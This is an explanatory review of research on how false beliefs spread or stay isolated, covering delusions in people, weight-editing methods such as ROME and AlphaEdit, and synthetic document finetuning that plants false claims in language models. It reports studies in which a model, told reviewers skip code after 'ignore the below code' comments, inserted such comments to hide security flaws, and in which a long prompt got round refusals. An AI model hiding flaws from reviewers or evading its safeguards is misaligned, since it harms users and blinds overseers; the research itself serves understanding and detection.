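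Keeping a false belief separate can therefore protect either that belief or the person's other beliefs. Which it protects depends on whether the person ever compares them. A patient recovering from Capgras delusion did compare them, reasoning that Mary could not suddenly vanish from a room: "Even though it has happened it couldn't." The patient's general belief about how people come and go had survived the delusion, and the patient used it to argue against what still seemed to have happened.

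### How far does a delusion spread?

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Delusion* reports a very strong link, with some exceptions, between a delusion being about a single topic and being *circumscribed*, meaning that it has little effect on other beliefs. For example, most Capgras patients, who believe an impostor has replaced someone close to them, do not conclude that strangers are replacing people everywhere. People with delusions about several topics, however, tend to build them into larger stories.

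Circumscribed delusions still draw on other beliefs. In *Cotard delusion*, people believe that they are dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a patient known as LU, who did not know how she had died but remembered coming to hospital with flu, and said, "Maybe I died of the flu." She had fitted the delusion to a fact about her illness, much as Capgras patients invent small differences in a spouse's appearance. But she could evidently still discuss her boyfriend's love for her, which she said she knew about. She connected the delusion to her other beliefs only as far as she needed to answer people's questions.

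Its effect on action varies more. Some people with Capgras delusion have attacked the supposed impostor, while others go on living with the "stranger" and never search for the missing spouse. Early in the twentieth century, the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler noticed that some patients with schizophrenia claimed to be kings or popes but did ordinary chores on the ward.

These cases are evidence that a human mind can keep one very strange belief while most of its other beliefs stay the same. They are weaker evidence about falsehoods that someone has planted in a healthy mind. If Coltheart and colleagues are right, a Capgras patient has an impaired ability to revise beliefs and a bodily response that seems to confirm the delusion every day, while someone who has merely heard that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome has neither.

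### If the belief goes unused, is it a belief?

A man who says his wife has vanished but never looks for her may seem not to believe what he says. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that beliefs, given the right desires, lead people to act "across contexts", which may distinguish beliefs from imaginings. By that standard, a compartmentalised falsehood is at best a doubtful case of belief. Some philosophers therefore suggest that Capgras patients, who say an impostor has replaced their spouse, believe only that it is *as if* this had happened, or that their attitude is something other than belief.

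Elga and Rayo reject one tempting reply open to fragmentation theorists, that a person believes whatever is available in at least one situation. They prefer a standard based on Eric Schwitzgebel's work, which associates each belief with a cluster of typical actions and reactions. We can properly say that someone believes a claim if their access table predicts enough of that cluster. A man who calls his wife an impostor, avoids her and changes the locks shows most of the cluster for that belief, and much more of it than a man who calls her an impostor and then sits down to dinner with her.

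This concedes part of the objection, since a falsehood that appears in very few situations will not count as a belief. But Elga and Rayo argue that a plain yes or no about belief would leave out too much. They imagine a second witness who does the reverse of the first, picking beardless men from line-ups and describing a bearded man to the artist. Both witnesses could truly be described as confused about the beard, or as believing both that the culprit had one and that he did not. To know which witness will pick out a man with a beard, a detective needs a description that includes the situations.

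## What else changes when one fact is edited in a model's weights?

A weight edit directly changes a small part of a model's weights. It comes closer to planting only one falsehood than anything that happens to people. Nobody argues with the model or shows it evidence, so if its answers about other facts also change, the cause is how the model stores what it has learned.

### How the edit works

Researchers who edit models describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", the subject is the Eiffel Tower, the relation is "is in" and the object is Paris. An edit keeps the subject and the relation but changes the object, for example from Paris to Rome.

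In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method that many later ones build on. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. They recorded its activations on text such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran the text again with random noise added to the subject's name, which made "Seattle" less likely. In further runs they kept the noise but restored one recorded activation at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

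Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues proposed that its second set of weights, W, works like a lookup table. A list of numbers called the *key* goes in and identifies the subject, and another list called the *value* comes out and carries what the model recalls about it. Their method, ROME (short for Rank-One Model Editing), then has three steps:

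1. Find the tower's key, by running the model on "Eiffel Tower" after various short random texts and averaging the results.
2. Search for a value that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The search penalises changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower stays a tower.
3. Change the table so that the old key returns the new value.

If k₁ is the tower's key and v₁ the new value, the new table is

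W′ = W + (v₁ − Wk₁)(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁),

where C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k₁ gives v₁, as intended. For any other key k, the output shifts by

(v₁ − Wk₁) × (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

The edit therefore affects every subject whose key overlaps with the tower's, in proportion to the overlap. Suppose keys had only two numbers and C made no difference. Let the Eiffel Tower's key be (1, 0), the Louvre's (0.8, 0.6) and the Statue of Liberty's (0, 1). Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome then applies 80% of the same change to the Louvre, whether or not the Louvre should move, and none to the Statue of Liberty.

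A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several neighbouring layers and can insert many facts at once, as Park and Jo explain in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Its formula balances getting the new facts right against preserving a large sample of old ones. In *AlphaEdit* (2024), Fang, Jiang and colleagues replaced this trade-off with a constraint. They take the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, K₀, and allow only changes Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0, so that the table returns the same values for those keys as before. In practice the protection is approximate, because they also allow changes in directions that the protected keys barely use.

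The constraint protects only the sampled keys, and it can shift the disturbance to others. In the two-number example, a change that leaves the Louvre unaffected must lie along the direction (0.6, −0.8). Moving the Eiffel Tower all the way to Rome along that direction pushes the Statue of Liberty 1.33 times as far the opposite way. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room to avoid such side effects.

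ROME looked very precise on the tests used in 2022. After an edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new object to the old one in almost every case, and in 96% of cases when Meng and colleagues rephrased the statement. For similar subjects whose object should not have changed, it preferred the right answer 75% of the time, compared with 78% before any edit. But the edited model also wrote false claims that were not part of the edit. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister, and elsewhere that he had invented the first vaccine. This resembles absorption, but the model had no evidence for either claim, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models make such guesses.

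### Testing the consequences

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argued that these tests missed the facts that should change along with the edited one. They called such changes ripple effects and built RippleEdits, a benchmark with six criteria. Their running example is an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

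| Criterion | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by a general rule | Prince is now Nicholas's sibling |
| Compositionality I | Questions that lead through the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's |
| Compositionality II | Questions that lead to the subject from elsewhere | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Nicholas |
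| Subject aliasing | Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Facts about the subject that should stay | Prince's mother is the same |

The benchmark has 2,000 edits based on facts recently added to the database Wikidata, 1,000 false edits about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 false edits about popular subjects. Each edit has about 19 to 27 questions. Cohen and colleagues counted an edit only if it had worked, and a question only if the model gave the right answers about the underlying facts before the edit. They tested ROME, MEMIT and an older method, MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight change. The models ranged from GPT-2 XL to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

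Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. At least 87% of answers were correct in every setting when the subject was called by another name. GPT-2 XL did much worse on four harder criteria, averaged over the three groups of edits.

| Criterion | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 39% | 27% | 29% |
| Compositionality I | 17% | 38% | 35% |
| Compositionality II | 14% | 38% | 39% |
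| Relation specificity | 34% | 38% | 39% |

Edited models were especially likely to get the consequences wrong for well-known subjects. When Cohen and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the edited model got 54% of the logical consequences right for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. A likely reason is that popular subjects have far more connected facts.

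The researchers also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. This scored 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-3, which they could test only in this way, averaged between 78% and 90% on the three groups, but it got only about a third of the logical consequences right for recent and popular subjects, partly because it often declined to answer. A model can also work out what would follow if Prince had another sibling without believing that he has one. The result suggests that the models could draw many of these inferences when the prompt stated the new fact, but that editing the weights did not lead them to do so.

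If an edited falsehood were isolated, a model that failed a question about its consequences would give its old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each of three models after ROME edits, and the model gave its old answer in only 20% to 27% of them. The rest were answers such as "unknown", wrong objects or irrelevant text. The samples include questions whose answers were supposed to stay the same, and repeating the old answer to those would not have been a failure. The figures therefore understate how often models kept an old answer that should have changed. Even so, the failures show that an edit can disrupt a related belief without replacing it with a sensible one.

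MQuAKE, a benchmark that Zexuan Zhong and co-authors published the same year, tests edited models on multi-step questions. For the Eiffel Tower edit, a question might be which river flows through the city where the tower stands. A model that combines the edited location with its other information about Rome should answer the Tiber. Hase and colleagues cite the MQuAKE and RippleEdits results as evidence that edits generalise poorly to related beliefs.

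### Wanted and unwanted ripples

Many more editing methods have appeared since then, but the problem remains. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, separated two kinds of ripple that an average score combines. For each edit from RippleEdits, they assembled one set of related facts that should change and another that should stay the same. They then edited GPT-J with five methods and measured how many facts in the first set changed to the right new answer and how many in the second went from right to wrong.

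| Method | Should change, and did | Should have stayed, but went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

An isolated falsehood would score close to zero in both columns, and a fully absorbed one would score close to 100% in the first and zero in the second. These edits produced most of the wanted consequences but damaged an even larger share of the neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same. The first column does not show progress since 2023, because Huang and colleagues built their own sets of related facts and scored them differently.

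AlphaEdit did the most damage, although Fang and colleagues designed it to protect what the model already knows. Its constraint protects a broad sample of facts from Wikipedia, whereas Huang and colleagues tested the model on the facts most closely related to the edited one. GLAME, which did the least damage, uses a network of linked facts to extend the edit to related ones.

Huang and colleagues also compared edits by how the model stores the surrounding facts. Facts that should have stayed the same went wrong more often when their keys were close to the edited fact's key or packed closely together. Facts that should have changed were most often updated correctly when their keys were a moderate distance from the edited fact's key. The table can hardly return very different values for two nearly identical keys, so it is hard to give a close neighbour a different new answer. These results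 fit the formula for the edit, but Huang and colleagues stress that they are correlations in naturally occurring facts.

Their own method plans new values for the edited fact and its neighbours together before it changes any weights. It abandons the edit if the planned values would not produce the intended answers, which happened for about 4% of requests on LLaMA 3, a model with 8 billion parameters. This resembles credibility-limited revision, except that the refusal depends on whether the edit looks workable, not on whether the new fact is plausible. On LLaMA 3 the method scored 72% for logical generalisation, compared with 63% for the best rival. All the methods in this comparison had received the related facts as further edits, so the models got many consequences wrong even though they did not have to work them out themselves.

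### Why ripples land where they do

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a property of two facts that would predict whether a change to one spreads to the other. They used the *gradient*, a list that gives, for every weight in the model, how much a small increase in that weight would raise the probability of a particular answer. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between two facts' gradients:

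GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(x), ∇P(y)).

The cosine similarity is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It should matter because moving the weights a small distance ε along the gradient for x changes the probability of y by about ε times the dot product of the two gradients. If the gradients are similar, a change that makes x more likely therefore also makes y more likely, whatever x and y are about.

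In tests of ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2, GradSim correlated with how well the wanted ripples came through, with a coefficient as high as 0.85. For facts that should have stayed the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation. They also report three failures, using an edit that makes the American actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- *Negation.* When asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the edited models also answered "Syria".
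- *Over-rippling.* When asked what language he speaks, a model might again answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic".
- *Other languages.* After an edit in English or Chinese, a bilingual model often failed to give the new answer in the other language.

Only the bilingual case straightforwardly fits the paper's summary, which attributes all three to low similarity. A fact's gradients in the two languages were almost unrelated, so an English edit can leave the Chinese version of the same belief unchanged, and the falsehood is then confined to one language. In contrast, a statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so an edit that raised the probability of "Syria" after one also raised it after the other. In the language question, the wrong answer "Syria" had a more similar gradient than the right answer "Arabic".

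In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) found a better predictor that also takes less computation. Their measure, CLaRE, compares the model's activations for the subjects of two facts, taken from one middle layer at the last token of each subject's name. The more similar the activations are, the more *entangled* the two facts. Baser and colleagues made edits with five methods on three models, and measured how far each edit shifted the model's predictions about 1,000 other facts. CLaRE's rank correlation with these shifts was between 0.70 and 0.92, while GradSim's was between 0.31 and 0.69. The correlations may be lower for randomly chosen facts, because the team picked pairs that covered a wide range of shifts, which can strengthen a correlation.

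Their collection of 11,427 facts lets an editor check in advance which ones an edit is likely to disturb, including some with no apparent connection to the edited fact. In one of their examples, editing a political fact changes a fact about music. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) also reports severe effects on 16.5% of unrelated facts.

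Neither measure tracks logical consequence. Both give the same score whichever fact comes first, but consequence usually runs one way. If the tower is in Rome, it must be in Italy, but it could be in Italy without being in Rome. GradSim also rates "is" and "is not" as similar, although they are logical opposites. In AGM theory, a belief changes because it conflicts with the new one or follows from it, but after a weight edit, a belief may change because the model happens to store the two similarly. The studies establish only correlations, but the formula for ROME gives a good reason to expect them.

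### A fact and its reverse

If the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle, then the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle. Even so, Meng and colleagues found that the model stores the two statements separately, so changing both takes two edits. ROME changes what the lookup table returns for the Space Needle's key. But a sentence that starts with "The iconic landmark in Seattle" leads the model to look up Seattle, and the edit was not designed to change that entry.

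The same gap explains why the early models in *But is it really in Rome* placed the tower in Paris again when they continued a passage about Paris. They were retrieving stored information about Paris, which the edit had not changed.

Ordinary training can leave a similar gap, called the *reversal curse*, so the problem is not merely a flaw in one editing technique. A model that has learned "A is B" from its training text may be unable to answer "A" when asked what B is. In AGM theory, an agent that accepts a statement also accepts its reverse, but a language model can learn one without the other. A falsehood about the tower may therefore not spread even to the same claim stated in reverse.

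### A test with an exact answer

Most of these studies rely on someone's judgment of which facts should change. Hase and colleagues instead built an artificial world in which they could calculate which facts should change. They took people, places and organisations from Wikidata and specified how some facts depend on others. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation, and their birthplace affects their likely citizenship. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world, some of which contradicted one another to create uncertainty. They then trained a small, 83-million-parameter model on only these sentences, and it memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 facts.

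For comparison, they applied Bayes's rule to the same sentences. The calculation counts how often each answer appears, adds one to every count, and divides each by the new total. If ten sentences say Arthur Green went to school A, two say school B, and none says school C, the only other school, then school C's probability is 1/15, or about 7%. They treated the edit as a batch of new sentences, 1,000 in one version of the test. If all of these say school C, its probability rises to 1,001/1,015, or nearly 99%.

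The calculation then works out Green's occupation by averaging over the schools:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school).

If 80% of people from school C are politicians and nobody from the other two schools is, the probability that Green is a politician rises from about 5% to 79%.

Hase and colleagues edited the model by finetuning a small addition to its weights, an approach that other researchers had found competitive with ROME. The table shows how often the model agreed with the Bayesian answer after edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question.

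| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact, such as where Green studied | 90% | 100% |
| A dependent fact, such as Green's occupation | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation as the edited fact, for someone else | 91% | 90% |
| The same relation as the dependent fact, for someone else | 98% | 98% |

The edited fact stayed almost perfectly isolated. The model learned the new school, but its predictions of the person's occupation almost never changed to match, and its facts about other people hardly changed. In one case, the edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university to one whose former students tend to become politicians, but the model did not predict that she was a politician. It gave a high probability to the sentence about her new university on its own, but not to the claim that the sentence "is true".

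The model was very small and reasoned badly even before the edit. For instance, the probabilities it gave to a statement and its negation often failed to add up to 1. The result is therefore weak evidence about a system that otherwise reasons well, and the authors expect that a larger model might do better.

The other concerns the standard, a Bayesian calculation that predicts a person's occupation from their school alone. The language model was also trained on sentences that stated the occupation directly. Its case resembles that of Abe, whose belief about Ms Smith's vote did not rest on his belief about her party. Someone who has read many times that Coates is a Hollywood producer might reasonably go on believing it after learning that she went to a different university. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models are possible. Under a different one, the language model's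 failure to update the occupation could look less like a mistake, though its failures of logic would still be mistakes.

### When the right consequences are unknown

Outside an artificial world, it is often impossible to say what an edited model ought to believe. Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with model editing, and this one is the most serious for anyone who wants to know whether a false belief is isolated.

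Cohen and colleagues, for example, mention an edit that moves Rome from Italy to France. They expect it to change the Colosseum's country, which clearly follows, and also the language people speak in Rome. Whether the language should change depends on whether Rome has always been French or France has only just acquired it, the same difference between revision and update that affected the tower. The edit doesn't specify which, because it contains only a subject, a relation and an object. An entrenchment ordering could settle the question, but the editor neither measures the model's ordering nor supplies one.

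Nobody can list all the consequences of a more drastic falsehood. Hase and colleagues ask whether, if the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. The consequences of a modest falsehood can be just as hard to work out when they are only probable. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but most people could not say by how much, and experts might disagree.

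The right consequences of an edit also depend on what the model already believed. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with someone who wants to know whether all ravens are black, has seen only black ones, and learns that an object they hadn't seen is a green apple. This settles the question if the apple was the last unseen object in the world, but it is almost no evidence if billions remain. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that took a model's background beliefs into account when judging its response to an edit.

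Benchmarks mainly test consequences that follow from fixed rules, such as the rule that if Ann is Bob's sibling, Bob is Ann's. A low score on these tests is good evidence that a model hasn't adjusted its other beliefs to fit a false one, but a high score doesn't show how well it handled less certain connections, which make up much of what people know about any subject.

Some isolation may even be sensible, because working out consequences takes effort. A person who hears a puzzling fact doesn't stop everything else to trace all its implications, and Hase and colleagues argue that a model with tasks to complete faces the same trade-off. But this doesn't justify the errors in these experiments, where the models had no competing task and often changed the wrong beliefs.

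Hase and colleagues also doubt that this kind of editing could produce rational revision. It makes one continuation of one sentence more probable, much like the next-word prediction that models are trained on, and that training does not require them to revise their other beliefs to fit new information. They are encouraged that models sometimes learn during finetuning to rely more on sources that have proved informative. Models may therefore have some ability to weigh evidence, but an edit alone provides no evidence.

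## Do falsehoods taught through many documents go deeper?

In *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF), researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, then train the target model on them. This plants the falsehood in much the same way that the model learned most facts in its original training, from many texts that took them for granted.

### How SDF works

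Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, tested the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It has four steps:

1. The researchers provide a *universe context*, a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true.
2. A language model sums up the description as a list of key facts. For each one, it thinks of kinds of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbooks, and then of specific documents of each kind.
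3. The model writes the documents, then criticises and rewrites them to remove placeholders and contradictions.
4. The researchers finetune the target model on the documents, usually about 40,000 of them, as if they were part of its original training text.

Slocum and colleagues mixed the synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and began each synthetic document with a short tag that the model reads but does not learn to produce. Without these precautions, the trained model tended to bring up the planted claim in unrelated conversations. The documents for one claim, at about 500 tokens each, total 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate.

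### A claim with a story around it

In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected, by 59% to 41%, an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state's constitution. One of the claims Slocum and colleagues planted was that the amendment had passed. In their universe context, it passes by 52% to 48% because of unexpectedly high turnout in rural counties. A ban on abortion after six weeks takes effect, and several other states hurry to hold similar votes.

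A story like this makes the claim more believable and answers questions that a bare claim leaves open. For example, the bare claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance leaves open whether a year on Earth would have a different length or something would keep it the same. Hase and colleagues raised this problem about weight edits. A universe context for the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome could specify whether someone had moved it there.

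The researchers have, in effect, already worked out some of the falsehood's consequences for the model. When the trained model mentions rural turnout in Kansas, it is repeating its training documents. Researchers can tell whether the model adjusts its other beliefs for itself only by testing it on consequences that the documents leave out.

The variety of the documents affects how far the claim spreads. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. Even when every document was a paraphrase of the universe context, the model asserted the claim when asked about it directly, and more variety made little difference to those answers. But variety greatly increased how often the model used the claim in other tasks.

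Belief was about equally strong whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Consistency mattered much more than the apparent authority of the sources. Wang and colleagues first reported that rewriting the documents greatly strengthened belief, but then found that the model writing the first drafts had not been given the universe context because of a bug, so some drafts contradicted it. Once they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly. A careful Bayesian reader would trust a good source more than an anonymous one, so if these models weigh evidence during training, they seem to do it crudely.

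### Acting on a claim and judging it

Wang and colleagues planted twelve false claims, mostly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and used four tests of belief. Two were multiple-choice quizzes, one of which offered the true and false versions side by side. A third used open-ended questions. In the most demanding test, the researchers gave the model full descriptions of both versions and asked it to reason about which was more likely to be true.

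The trained models accepted most of the claims, but scores on the most demanding test fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. The clearest example is the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Haiku used the inverse-cube law to solve a physics problem, but when it saw the two laws described together, it identified the inverse-square law as the real one. Slocum and colleagues found the same split in a larger model.

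To solve a gravity problem, the model has to use a law of gravity, but it doesn't have to consider whether the law is right. The model's original knowledge survived the training, and a direct comparison was enough to recover it, so the falsehood was compartmentalised.

Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments shows an even sharper split between action and judgment. They planted the claim that human reviewers always skip computer code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code", then instructed the model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote for users. The model sometimes acted on the claim by putting these comments in its code, although it almost always recognised the claim as false when it compared the true and false versions. Stating the claim in the prompt had the same effect, so SDF was not needed.

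A third experiment comes closer to producing an isolated false belief. Wang and colleagues trained Haiku on false instructions for several dangerous tasks, such as making the poison ricin. When they used a long prompt to get around the model's refusals, it nearly always gave the false version, such as a petrol bomb recipe that called for orange juice and baking soda. The models trained on false chemistry did no worse on a test of college chemistry. This is a good sign for anyone who wants to overwrite a single piece of dangerous knowledge, though a general chemistry test would probably miss damage to facts close to the false ones.

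### Prompting, editing and documents compared

Slocum and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and sorted the claims into four classes by how much of the model's existing knowledge counted against them. A model's knowledge *cutoff* is the date its training text ends.

| Class | Example of a planted claim | What tells against it |
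|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history |

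They planted each claim in three ways: prompting, weight editing, and SDF. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and used the most effective one. For weight editing, they broke the universe context into single-sentence facts and then used AlphaEdit.

They tested whether the model used the claim when doing practical tasks, answering questions about the claim's consequences and making rough numerical estimates. They also tested whether it kept to the claim under pressure.

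| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks, such as writing code | Uses the claim, unless it is egregious | Mostly ignores it | Uses the claim, unless it is egregious |
| Consequences and estimates | Uses the claim | Mostly ignores it | Uses the claim |
| A warning that its training included something false | Often drops the claim | Does not hold it | Mostly keeps it |
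| Criticising a text that makes the claim | Often drops the claim | Does not hold it | Keeps it, except for the least plausible claims |
| A four-turn debate | Often drops the claim | Does not hold it | Keeps it for most classes |

A third model judged which version of the facts each answer fitted better, and the researchers left out answers that were too ambiguous to classify. We can therefore learn little from the scores about models whose answers wavered between the two versions.

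One planted claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked the models whether a master's degree in finance should require courses in psychology and neuroscience. The SDF model recommended the courses and cited the invented scientists from the universe context. The prompted model gave almost the same answer. The AlphaEdit model gave arguments on both sides and did not mention the claim.

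Much of that answer came straight from the documents, but some effects went beyond them. A false belief about gravity changed the SDF model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The documents were all in English, but SDF models gave the false answers equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. By contrast, Qin and colleagues had found that weight edits in English often failed to carry over into Chinese. These results support absorption for plausible claims.

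AlphaEdit often planted one aspect of a story without the rest, so at most it produced a partly isolated falsehood. The comparison with SDF is somewhat unfair, because AlphaEdit swaps one short object for another and has no natural way to handle a sentence like "The 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by a surprisingly narrow margin". Giving AlphaEdit many more versions of each fact did not help. The size of the weight change is probably not the main problem, because SDF also worked when Slocum and colleagues restricted it to rank-one changes, the simplest form a weight change can take, although the model then had to go through the documents ten times.

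### How the story defends the claim

In the Kansas example, the researchers warned both models that they had just learned something false. The prompted model then said that voters had defeated the amendment, but the SDF model still said that it had passed. The researchers also showed the SDF model its own answer, told it that a different model with false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong. The SDF model quibbled about whether courts were still blocking the six-week ban.

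In the debate, the opposing model argued that such a narrow win could hardly have changed the law immediately. The SDF model replied that turnout in rural counties had been high and that court challenges were continuing, two details from the universe context. The researchers had therefore already supplied the auxiliary assumptions the model needed to protect the claim. The opponent's argument was also weak, since a narrow majority can pass an amendment as well as a wide one can.

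Slocum and colleagues also confronted SDF models with facts about the wider world that contradicted the planted claims. The models generally kept the claims and often made vague remarks that the matter required "a nuanced understanding". Such a reply asserts that two beliefs are compatible without changing either, so the model keeps the falsehood without integrating it with its other beliefs. Counting only how often models keep a claim would not show whether they had integrated it.

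By contrast, the prompted model often dropped the false claim when told to think critically, though it used the claim in many tasks, sometimes as skilfully as the SDF model. The falsehood stayed separate from the model's original belief, which was still available whenever there was reason to question the instructions.

### Which falsehoods looked like knowledge from inside?

The researchers then trained a linear probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the planted claims. For most claims planted by prompting or SDF, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Egregious claims were the main exception. Wang and colleagues had found a similar reversal in Haiku with a probe trained on correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish.

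This is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because the prompted model also passed the test but then often gave up the claims under pressure. An ordinary probe may detect which version the model is currently using, even if the model would later abandon that version.

Slocum and colleagues therefore built a stricter test, which they call *adversarial probing*. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and included 20 facts they had not planted in the test. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The ordinary probe had been trained only on statements that nobody had planted, whereas this one could use any feature that distinguished planted falsehoods from true statements. They included the planted truths so that the probe would not merely learn to recognise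 synthetic documents.

The probe caught most of the falsehoods. It missed only SDF claims about recent events: all of those set after the cutoff and three of the five set before it. When the researchers made the task easier by leaving the planted truths out of the training, the probe caught more of the claims set before the cutoff but still none of those set after it.

Detecting a false claim with a probe does not show that the model disbelieves it. The researchers found that their probe relied partly on features linked to hypothetical scenarios and partly on how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have been detecting traces of that wording. A model could fully accept a claim that it also represents as surprising.

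The claims that escaped detection also conflicted least with what the model already believed. A model has read nothing about events after its training cutoff, so accepting a claim about them is close to the case covered by the Vacuity postulate, in which an agent adds a new belief and keeps all its old ones. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so the model often found the false version more likely even before it was trained on the false documents. The adversarial probing results therefore show that a false belief can closely resemble knowledge when it fits what the model already accepts. They include no example of a falsehood that contradicts basic knowledge and still goes undetected.

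Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which claims would take hold from the probability the model gave, before training, to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well SDF worked. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this less well. Plausible claims took hold after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious ones was still growing at 40,000. SDF models had no fixed line between claims they accepted and claims they refused, unlike the systems in credibility-limited revision.

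### Do related beliefs move too?

Most of these tests measure what the model says or does with the planted claim. Probes can also measure related beliefs directly. Two small Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, were trained with SDF on three of Wang and colleagues' egregious claims: bad advice about baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that sums have different answers in different places. Before and after training, a probe estimated how likely each model found the planted claim and 20 statements that the claim would make more likely.

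| Claim | 3 billion: claim | 3 billion: related statements | 8 billion: claim | 8 billion: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| Dwarf planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| Mathematics | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

In the smaller model, related statements rose along with every claim, as we would expect if the model had absorbed the claims. But statements on unrelated subjects also shifted, so the change was not very selective. In the larger model, unrelated statements mostly stayed the same. Related statements shifted to fit the claim about mathematics, but for the claims about baking and the dwarf planet, they hardly changed or changed in the wrong direction. By this measure, those two falsehoods were close to isolated.

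However, some of the connections were loose. One statement related to the dwarf planet was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. A well-informed person could learn of a new dwarf planet and reasonably leave their belief about the curricula almost unchanged.

A belief's starting probability did not protect it from change. Related statements that began near 0 rose the most, and those that began near 1 tended to fall. If a high probability meant deep entrenchment, the opposite should have happened. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because a statement at 0.95 has little room to rise. Random error would also pull extreme readings towards the middle, but unrelated statements didn't show this trend, so error is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

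This is consistent with the finding that plausible claims are easier to plant, because the amount a belief changes is different from its final level. In the larger model, belief in the baking claim rose by 0.38 to only 0.47, while belief in the dwarf planet claim rose by 0.09 to 0.94.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that distance also matters for opinions. Training a model on liberal or conservative conversations shifted its answers less on questions further from the training topics, though it still affected a practical task that tested for gender bias.

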